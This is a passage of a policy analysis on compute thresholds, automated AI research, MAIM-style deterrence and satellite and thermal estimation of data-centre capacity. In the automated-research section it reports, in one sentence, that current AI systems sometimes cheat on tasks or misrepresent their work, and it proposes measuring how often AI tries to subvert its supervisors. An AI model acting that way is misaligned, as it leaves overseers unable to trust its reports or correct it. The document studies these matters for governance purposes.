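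The EU, California and New York all avoid this by counting a model's total compute. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, treated fine-tuning separately. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. MIRI's draft treaty also has a separate limit for post-training, but it applies that limit to each run and sets no total for the model. Inspectors would see every round above 10²² FLOP, so they could notice a series of rounds building on one another, but the treaty would be stronger if it gave them a total to enforce.

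Running totals are hard to keep when a model's history isn't clear. A developer can use a large model's output to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well, and the smaller one starts with a new count. The original version of New York's act covered these smaller models if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq. The amended definition of a frontier model doesn't mention them.

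### Better algorithms

A fixed number of FLOP also yields more capability each year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the training compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's runs of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. The threshold for monitored clusters would become outdated sooner, because one H100 could do the work of today's 16 in about two and a half years.

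These dates are sensitive to the growth rate, and the past rate may not continue. In the next table, the threefold rate is the published estimate, and the other two are for comparison only.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁶ after | One H100 matches today's 16 after |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

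Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of average progress. A regulator could plan for a steady threefold decline a year, but would get little warning of a jump like that.

MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well as training. Its draft would ban work that significantly improves general-purpose AI but allow research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues say that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that if methods keep improving under a compute cap, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Their argument is sound if the threefold trend continues, but it also means the treaty would depend heavily on controlling what researchers do, which is much harder to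 measure than chips.

### Research that needs no new building

If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, a developer could make faster progress without adding chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' own figures on how far this has gone. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent in roughly the half-year to August 2026. OpenAI and Google give less precise accounts, describing AI as involved in nearly all such work.

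These figures come from the companies, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent. The paper's 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The share of code written by AI is an especially poor measure of research speed, because AI can write a lot of code that people still have to plan, test and correct. Chan, Winter and colleagues also note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

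*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures. These include how a company divides its chips among uses, how much of its research budget goes on computing instead of people, how many researchers it employs and how they spend their time. Others are how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to subvert the people supervising it. No single measure is reliable, but several together could be informative. For example, if a company's headcount stayed flat while it shifted more of its chips to running AI researchers, automation would be a likely explanation. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and chip use from public sources. For more sensitive data, the paper suggests confidential reports to governments.

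Automated research would matter most if better AI produced still better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe this feedback using *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to speed up the next, and if it is below 1, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. A threefold fall in the compute needed for a given capability would then take about five weeks instead of a year.

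The feedback loop may well face other obstacles. The estimates rest on limited data and simple models. If researchers have to test new ideas in experiments that grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that the loop can't take off without more chips. Training runs can also take three months or more. A limit on chips would therefore probably slow automated research, but nobody yet knows by how much.

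Current reporting rules do little to help governments find out what share of a company's research is done by AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that existing rules either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside a company or don't specify what the company should report about it. California's rules are a partial exception, since they require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company could comply fully without disclosing how much of its research AI was doing.

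### Limits rewritten as they are approached

A limit can also fail because someone changes it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the safeguards a model needs on what the model can do. Earlier versions pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor and Transformer reported. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

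Semafor described the purpose as avoiding slower development. The exception for a company without a lead implies a more specific reason, that stopping alone would let less careful competitors move ahead. This is a serious argument, and even people who want a halt accept part of it. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They concluded that all countries have to stop together, whereas Anthropic's policy allows the company to continue until it has a lead.

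The exception means the pledge would lapse in a close race, when it would be most useful. No company would then have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same rule, none of them would have to pause.

It is less clear that Anthropic changed the policy because the old one was about to constrain it. The timing is suggestive, because its AI quickly took on more research over the next six months. But a company that had lost faith in acting alone would have made the same change. Dropping the pledge left Anthropic freer to decide when to pause, and it still paused some of its riskier training that summer.

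Legislators also rewrite limits. As Mondaq explains, New York's original act identified large developers by their total spending on computing for frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. Because this limit was cumulative, it could have caught gradual growth. The 2026 amendment replaced it with the test of $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as bringing the law closer to California's, which could make it easier for companies to comply in both states. A new company with several billion dollars of investors' money and few customers could now train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties.

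### What better rules could add up

The simplest way to stop repeated training from staying under a fixed limit is to add up the compute used, as the three laws already do for models. A similar total for a developer would cover many models and sites, but it would need a time limit, because even a small laboratory running 16 H100s would eventually pass 10²⁴ FLOP. A total over the previous 12 months would distinguish rapid growth from long, slow use. It would still miss capacity that a company had installed but not yet used for training.

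Rules on common ownership would stop a company from dividing its computing among subsidiaries. California and New York already have a suitable definition of an affiliate, which covers anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, but they use it only to add up revenue. Extending it to compute should be fairly easy. However, the company that owns chips is often not the one using them. Anthropic uses Amazon's campus in Indiana, for example, and OpenAI uses Oracle's in Abilene. A good rule would therefore count both the chips a company owns and those it rents, and would need a way to avoid counting them twice in national totals.

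Scheduled revision keeps a threshold from going out of date, but someone has to decide what it should track. From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier". That aim pushes the threshold up as models grow, whereas a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability would have to come down as algorithms improved. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, three years of growth at the pace of the largest sites (3.3-fold a year) would raise the threshold to about 3.6 × 10²⁷, while three years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would lower it to about 3.7 × 10²⁴, a nearly thousandfold difference. Raising the threshold with the frontier spares smaller companies, but it also makes each increase in scale the new baseline.

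How quickly a limit can be revised also matters. California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself, but has no fixed timetable. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Even that might be too slow if automated research compressed a year of progress into five weeks.

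Triggers based on what a model can do would avoid most of this arithmetic. The EU already allows for them, and Scher and colleagues would prefer them if a model's abilities could be reliably predicted before training, but nobody can do that. A test after training may come too late because the weights are easy to copy by then, so tests during the run, with the power to pause it, would be more useful. California lets each large developer set and change its own capability thresholds, but requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

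None of these repairs would cap the chips themselves. If governments are worried about how quickly a company or a rival could pass a limit once it decided to, they would need something like the production limit in MIRI's draft. They would then have to decide how much lawful, monitored capacity is too much, which the EU, California and New York have so far left to the companies building it.

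## Deterrence when a rival grows by small steps

A government that fears a rival's AI build-up can threaten to stop it by force, even without a treaty. The best-known proposal for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They predicted that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and wanted governments to turn that impulse into an orderly system of deterrence. Critics soon asked how the system would deal with a rival that keeps adding capacity without ever making an obvious bid.

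### What MAIM is meant to deter

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, a state with sole access to superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Other states could not rely on that state's promises to behave well. They would also have to worry that it might lose control of the system, endangering its allies as much as its enemies.

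Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, helps to explain the difference. In its nuclear model, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the other side, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. If I is 2 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 104 when π is one-half and 920 when π is one-tenth. A reliable second strike therefore makes waiting safe. The model assumes that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive work, has no second strike because the winner dominates the loser completely. A state that waited too long could no longer respond.

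The political scientist James Fearon rejects that assumption in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects nuclear states to remain able to retaliate, even against a rival with AGI, with the help of submarines, decoys and isolated control systems. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds in the same volume that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, so even a mistaken fear could start a war.

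Under MAIM, states would watch one another through espionage and respond to a threatening project in escalating stages. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) describes the proposed stages as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and finally hostilities that extend beyond AI. Starting with the mildest stage gives the other side a chance to back down.

The main activity to deter is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than AI that merely assists researchers. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs designing the next generation without human researchers. Proponents of deterrence single out the recursion because it could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability.

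### Delaney's objection and his 25 per cent

AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to another country to justify an attack. Even self-improving research, the obvious candidate, develops continuously and has no clear boundary. The United States, which he assumes is ahead, could therefore use salami tactics, raising its installed compute and the size of its training runs so slowly that China never sees a clear break that would prompt it to act. China would be like the defender in the earlier accept-or-retaliate game, for whom no single step is worth a fight.

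Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had raised this problem more briefly in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Wildeford in April 2025. In the later essay he also gives two counterpoints. First, ambiguity can deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that none would. Second, a graduated response can reveal an unannounced red line. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, so Washington would learn that it had gone too far while there was still time to negotiate.

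He then estimates how likely MAIM is to operate in practice, by putting a probability on each of three premises.

| Premise | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

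Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, and possibly by much more. He treats whether a stable peace would follow and whether MAIM is a good idea as separate questions.

The number is also a poor guide to whether slicing would work. Slicing is a reason to doubt the second premise, and the chance that the argument fails there is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent. But that 28 per cent also covers China's fear of escalation, its hope of catching up by copying American models, and the strong norm against attacking civilian data centres. (Iranian drones have since damaged data centres in the Gulf, but during a wider war and apparently not to stop a bid for superintelligence.)

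Delaney's definitions make the 25 per cent figure even harder to interpret. The second premise already includes the six-month delay, so the first two premises alone would put the probability of that delay at 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the probability that the delay occurs and the United States also gives way. Read strictly, neither figure includes the best outcome for MAIM's supporters, in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack and China never has to carry one out.

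Slicing also has a drawback for the leader. Delaney notes that China has little to fear if its own AI stays nearly as good, because the danger comes from the gap. If the United States had to grow slowly enough to avoid alarming China, China would have more time to catch up, which is part of what MAIM was supposed to achieve. Slicing defeats MAIM only if each step looks routine and the gap still keeps widening.

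### Abecassis on lines that nobody can monitor

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and to communicate it clearly. He thinks MAIM struggles with all three.

A red line drawn at fully automated research comes very late. The AI that writes ordinary software could soon be designing its successor, which leaves a very short breakout time. Progress toward the line is also gradual, because each new model speeds up researchers a little more. The share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision has risen quickly, but no percentage marks the start of a recursion. A company could keep a few people in charge of approvals and get most of the speed of full automation without ever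 crossing the line.

Drawing the line earlier, at abilities that would make a recursion possible, is also difficult. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model built to write software also gets better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict these abilities before training, and they can increase them considerably afterwards. A foreign government would have to judge both the abilities and their potential growth from a distance.

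Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to act. Chan, Winter and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold speed-up in about 18 months is roughly consistent with that, although it rests on limited data. But the reply leaves open how a rival would recognise the start of a recursion, and a long, smooth transition could make that harder.

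Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. MAIM's proponents say that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence begins with each state's own spying, which they expect to work because security at most AI laboratories is lax. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, agrees that American laboratories are badly protected but thinks that Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate (AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025)). Spying might then show China enough to make credible threats without inspections, while the United States would still have to guess.

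As an alternative, Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centres. Governments can count chips more easily than they can measure research autonomy, and a numerical limit would let them see when small additions add up to a breach. But a rival could still build right up to the limit, and commercial data centres may have passed it already. Colossus 2, for example, is above a limit of one million H100-equivalents at a single site. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits, since it would prevent advanced AI altogether rather than deter one use of it.

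He also doubts the threat itself. Sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it, and delay may not deter a state that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated. He has seen the United States and China sabotage each other in two tabletop exercises, and progress usually slowed but continued. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. It could push a determined rival towards less risky methods, and if the rival hardened its sites at great expense, that would reveal its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but much more modest than the claim that MAIM keeps anyone from bidding for dominance.

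### Attacking on poor information

Arnold's own criticism is that states can't observe each other's AI well enough to know when to intervene. Chips, computing capacity and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but watching them doesn't reveal progress in algorithms, model designs and the use of data. He cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because it had needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models. Progress may also come in spurts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Spying can add to the tension, because the secrets that would reassure a government about its rival would also help that government catch up.

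Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned in March 2025, in the first published RAND critique, that a state might attack too early because it misjudged its rival's progress. Arnold describes how this could happen on both sides. Each expects a strike if the other believes superintelligence is close, so each has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They see agreed ladders, talks about red lines and verification as ways to reduce them. (Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's critique and this reply.)

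MAIM's proponents are right that the fear would exist anyway. But they also expect, and want, norms to change so that states more readily accept sabotage of a rival's superintelligence project. If that happened, the same ambiguous satellite image would be more likely to lead to an attack. Whether MAIM lowers the overall risk therefore depends on what happens first. Inspections and talks could prevent mistakes if they came first, but if attacks became acceptable before governments could see what they were attacking, MAIM would make the RAND scenario more likely.

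### Does a vague threat stop the next small step?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't always need clear red lines, which critics say MAIM lacks. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. Laws also influence behaviour through vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone.

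Another reason for vagueness, according to Mueller, is that a state that knows exactly where a red line is can safely go right up to it, whereas a less precise threat might have kept it further away. This would matter for compute, because a builder can plan its capacity to the nearest megawatt.

A hypothetical example shows when this works. Suppose a leading state plans ten equal additions to its compute and sees a 10 per cent risk that the first will make its rival respond. The leader might be certain that the rival will respond to one of the ten, and think each equally likely. In that case, if an addition draws no response, the leader should see the next one as riskier. Or the leader might think there is an even chance that the rival is bluffing and will never respond, and that a serious rival would have a 20 per cent chance of responding to each addition. The lack of a response then makes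 a bluff more likely, so the leader should see the next addition as less risky.

| Steps taken without a response | Risk of the next step if a line certainly exists | Risk of the next step if the rival may be bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Three | 14% | 7% |
| Five | 20% | 5% |
| Nine | 100% | 2% |

If the leader is sure that a line exists but doesn't know where, a vague threat gets stronger as it advances, because each new step is more likely to cross the line. Suppose there are ten possible steps, and a response would do the leader as much harm as eight steps would do it good. A leader that weighed each step separately would stop after two or three. If it suspected a bluff, it would take all ten unless the rival responded, because each step that drew no response would make the next look safer.

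Dividing the growth into steps doesn't reduce the total risk. The chance of provoking the rival is 100 per cent with one leap and about 45 per cent with ten steps. Taking steps lets the leader stop after the rival's first response, which is likely to be milder if the step was small.

This puts Delaney's two counterpoints in conflict. Ambiguity deters a small step only if even the first response would hurt, but a graduated response starts gently so that the line can become clear without a war. If the harm from the first response only equalled the leader's gain from two steps, a leader certain that a line existed would keep going for at least eight of the ten steps, unless the rival responded sooner. It could then stop and keep most of what it had built. The first response would still help by replacing a vague threat with a clear one, but by then the rival would have to accept the earlier steps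 or try to reverse them.

A rival might not respond to a small step, as the accept-or-retaliate game showed, and the leader can work this out. So a vague threat is much better at deterring a sudden leap than the next small step. The examples that MAIM's defenders use are consistent with this. Bringing down the American grid would be a very large step, while Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal. His NATO example suggests that ambiguity limits how far Russia goes, not that it prevents every incursion. He claims only that an ambiguous threat could deter the United States from "fully racing".

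Evidence from inside the leading state would help separate the two effects. If a vague threat deterred small steps, officials or companies would cut or postpone ordinary phases after a warning, even though chips, power and customers were available, and their additions would shrink as they approached the suspected line. If it deterred only leaps, they would drop plans for a single huge government project but keep building commercial phases on schedule. If their additions grew each time the threatening state stayed silent, that would suggest they had stopped believing the threat.

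The build-up so far isn't enough to settle the question. The latest addition at Colossus 2 was about twice the size of the one before, but customer demand could explain that. Abecassis also noted in April 2025 that states had not yet begun to threaten each other's AI projects in this way. A useful test would need a specific warning and records of how the leader's plans changed afterwards.

MAIM's supporters rely only partly on ambiguity. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a pro-MAIM essay in TIME, argues that the United States must make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want continuing talks to make vague lines more precise. That would help against slicing if the lines covered total capacity or the pace of growth. A more precise line on a recursion would not limit the computing capacity built up before it.

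### When ordinary growth looks like a bid for dominance

Because slicing can make a dangerous project look ordinary, a state that fears it may mistake a rival's ordinary project for a threat. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In this scenario, American officials activate their sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

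Such mistakes could easily outnumber correct alarms, because bids for dominance would be much rarer than commercial expansions. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose 2 of every 100 large expansions are part of a bid, and an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of the bids and 10 per cent of the rest. It would raise about 12 alarms, of which about 10 would be false. For most alarms to be correct, the agency would have to flag less than 2 per cent of ordinary projects.

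A fixed threshold for "too much" could also cause false alarms, because routine growth soon passes it. If a rival had decided in September 2024 to treat any further addition as large as Colossus 1 as a bid for dominance, it would have been reacting to one phase of the Abilene campus little more than a year later.

Looking more closely at the buildings might not help, because the same chips can serve customers, train a model or run automated researchers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, point out that military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable and that inspections intrusive enough to separate them could expose secrets. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about who is ahead. In a crisis, even an unjustified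 fear of a first strike could make either of them quick to attack.

Some evidence suggests the danger is less immediate. Rendall and colleagues don't think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller thinks China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would then disrupt their plans. But a state with that strategy would still build many data centres to use what it copied, and Washington might think it was trying to build its own AGI.

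### How much to reveal about data centres

Supporters of MAIM should want rivals to be able to see data centres and, if necessary, disable them. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters build the sites away from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can follow progress inside them. He also recommends making China more aware of the dangers of racing, and preparing war plans in case leaders suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. For those who would rather the United States raced ahead, he suggests hardening the sites, spreading training across several of them, threatening severe retaliation and reassuring China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it. He thinks both groups should invest in verification research.

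RAND researchers distrust a peace that depends on AI industries being easy to attack. Mueller warns that a state can't maximise both its own protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rival, and that sharing information may make a rival less suspicious but better able to strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make the whole AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. A state with a resilient industry could probably disclose where its sites are more safely, because losing one would matter less.

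However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resilient to covert sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop them would have only military force left. This would remove the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, including the mild early response that was supposed to reveal a red line.

The different fears also call for different disclosures. Abecassis's earlier lines would require accurate counts of chips, both in total and at each site. To answer Delaney's objection, a state would have to publish the planned total and the schedule, so that its rival could judge the whole expansion before the first phase. Only credible evidence of what the chips were doing could prevent Arnold's false alarm, and that is the most sensitive of the three disclosures. A Chinese official can already find the planned final capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Epoch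 AI's public list, but the list doesn't show whether the campus's chips will serve customers or run automated researchers.

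## Signs of expansion that can be seen from outside

Epoch AI compiles its public list mostly from sources that anyone can obtain, such as company statements, local permits and commercial satellite images. According to Epoch AI, the 96 sites on the list have a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. A government can use the same sources along with its national technical means, which are the satellites and signals intelligence that states use to monitor each other without consent.

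These methods usually reveal a large new campus well before it opens. They are much worse at revealing new chips in an old building, or a small site whose owner wants to hide it.

### Abilene from bare land to running chips

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good site to follow because outsiders have unusually many sources on it.

The first signs of a campus appear in records of land purchases and, sometimes, tax negotiations with the county. Epoch AI used a tax agreement to study another Texas project by Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus. Applications for air permits are often more useful because they list the backup generators and can include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Owners often buy enough generators to cover a site's peak demand, so an observer can estimate that demand by adding up the generators' capacity, although the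 largest new sites increasingly have much less backup. A builder can delay these signs by applying under a subsidiary's name or starting work before applying.

Grid operators sometimes publish large requests for electricity, as MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, did in 2024. Orders for turbines and transformers are harder to see because they are private contracts, but suppliers like to advertise their work, and one contractor has talked publicly about its part in Meta's Hyperion campus. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers could also disclose documents privately to help reveal hidden sites. The equipment is visible once it arrives, and satellite pictures of Abilene show the substations and gas turbines.

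Earthworks are hard to hide. The European Sentinel-2 satellites take free, frequent images that show cleared land and new roofs, though not details as small as a fan. Epoch AI used them to date the early stages of construction at Abilene. Such images can also help find a site. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of Madison County, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. The sites Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so newly cleared land usually gives at least a year's warning.

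Sharper images, at 30 centimetres per pixel or finer, show the cooling equipment. At Abilene, Epoch AI's researchers identified rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each as air-cooled chillers. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, they judged from an image taken on 26 September 2025 that the first two buildings were probably fully operational, though the first chips had arrived only in June.

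Chips can't be counted from above, so Epoch usually infers a site's chips from its owner's recent purchases, assuming about three months between a sale and the chips' first use. Governments have better access to information about sales. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that customs officials look for imports far beyond the needs of a region's known sites, and that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware.

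Lead times for land, orders, finance and hiring are rough in the table below, because companies take these steps in different orders.

| Sign | Lead time before operation | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchases and tax agreements | Often two years or more | Location and room for growth | Whether anyone will build |
| Permit applications | About two years in the United States | Planned buildings, generators and turbines | Changes of plan, or work without a permit |
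| Requests for grid power | Often two years or more | Expected peak demand | How much of it will supply AI chips |
| Turbine and transformer orders | Over five years for some large turbines, weeks for some mobile ones | Planned power supply | The number of chips |
| Loans and investment | Varies, often before construction | Budget | How much the owner will spend on chips |
| Earthworks and roofs | One to 3.6 years | Area and pace of construction | Computing capacity |
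| Hiring | Varies, probably months for operating staff | Kind of work planned | Size, since a large site needs few people |
| Cooling equipment | Months | Heat the site can remove, and so its likely IT power | Type of chip, or whether any are running |
| Chip shipments | About three months | Computing capacity | Final location, if a buyer resells them |
| Heat | None | Whether the site is running | What the chips are doing |

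The most useful signs for estimating compute come late. An observer who waits for chip shipments can make a much better estimate than one who acts on a land deal, but will have only about three months to use it.

### Counting fans in Omaha

A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch's researchers distinguish the two by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. (In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables are still visible.) They then use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips can draw, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the equipment has to remove.

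One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's researchers have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and for this building it gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. They could check the result because a permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

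144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. The next step is to convert cooling capacity to IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. It must be at least 1, and it can't exceed the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power, which Epoch takes as 1.2 for Google. The building's IT power is therefore between about 175 and 210 megawatts. To convert this to compute, Epoch estimates which chips Google had available when the building opened, then divides the IT power by the power each chip uses, including its share of the server's power. For the whole Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents as of September 2026.

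The Omaha example makes the method look more accurate than it is. Owners can run the same cooling equipment in different ways, so in principle its true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch's researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But they had tuned the model partly on those figures, so it may be less accurate at a new site. Epoch's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, would put Omaha between 170 and 330 megawatts. The estimate of its compute is even less certain, because it also depends on a guess about the chips.

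Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. When Epoch's researchers first studied Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they knew was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

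Using several sources is the best protection against such errors. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Outsiders can repeat much of this work because Epoch publishes its formulas. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch does not explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a rival model to companies, so the public can't easily compare the two.

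### What heat adds

Cooling equipment shows how much heat a site could remove, but a finished building may be idle. Thermal cameras can show whether it is operating, because running chillers and substations are warmer than their surroundings.

In March 2026 SynMax, a company that sells data on industrial projects, used a drone to take thermal images of the data centre campus in Vineland, New Jersey. One 50-megawatt building was complete, with its cooling equipment installed, and had reportedly started up the previous October. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concludes from the images that the building was not operating. An analyst relying on announcements or ordinary pictures would have counted its 50 megawatts as in use. SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* describes similar flights over two campuses in Ashburn, Virginia, in December 2025, after which the company changed the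 recorded status of projects whose heat didn't match it.

A thermal picture goes out of date quickly. By August most of the gas generators at Vineland were running.

Drones also need access to the airspace, which a rival state can refuse. Satellites don't need that permission, and SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that they can detect when a site starts operating. SatVu sells the images, as SynMax sells its reports, so buyers should want independent tests of how often either company is wrong. Even a perfect thermal image couldn't distinguish a training run from a chatbot serving customers, because both turn electricity into heat.

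### More compute in the same building

A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. This works out at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI chips per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. An owner who replaced every chip after three years would therefore have

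1.6³ ≈ 4.1

times as much compute without drawing any more power. The same trend lets an owner keep compute constant in an ever smaller site.

| Years of progress in chips | H100-equivalents on 130 megawatts | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 130 megawatts |
| 1 | 160,000 | 81 megawatts |
| 2 | 256,000 | 51 megawatts |
| 3 | 410,000 | 32 megawatts |

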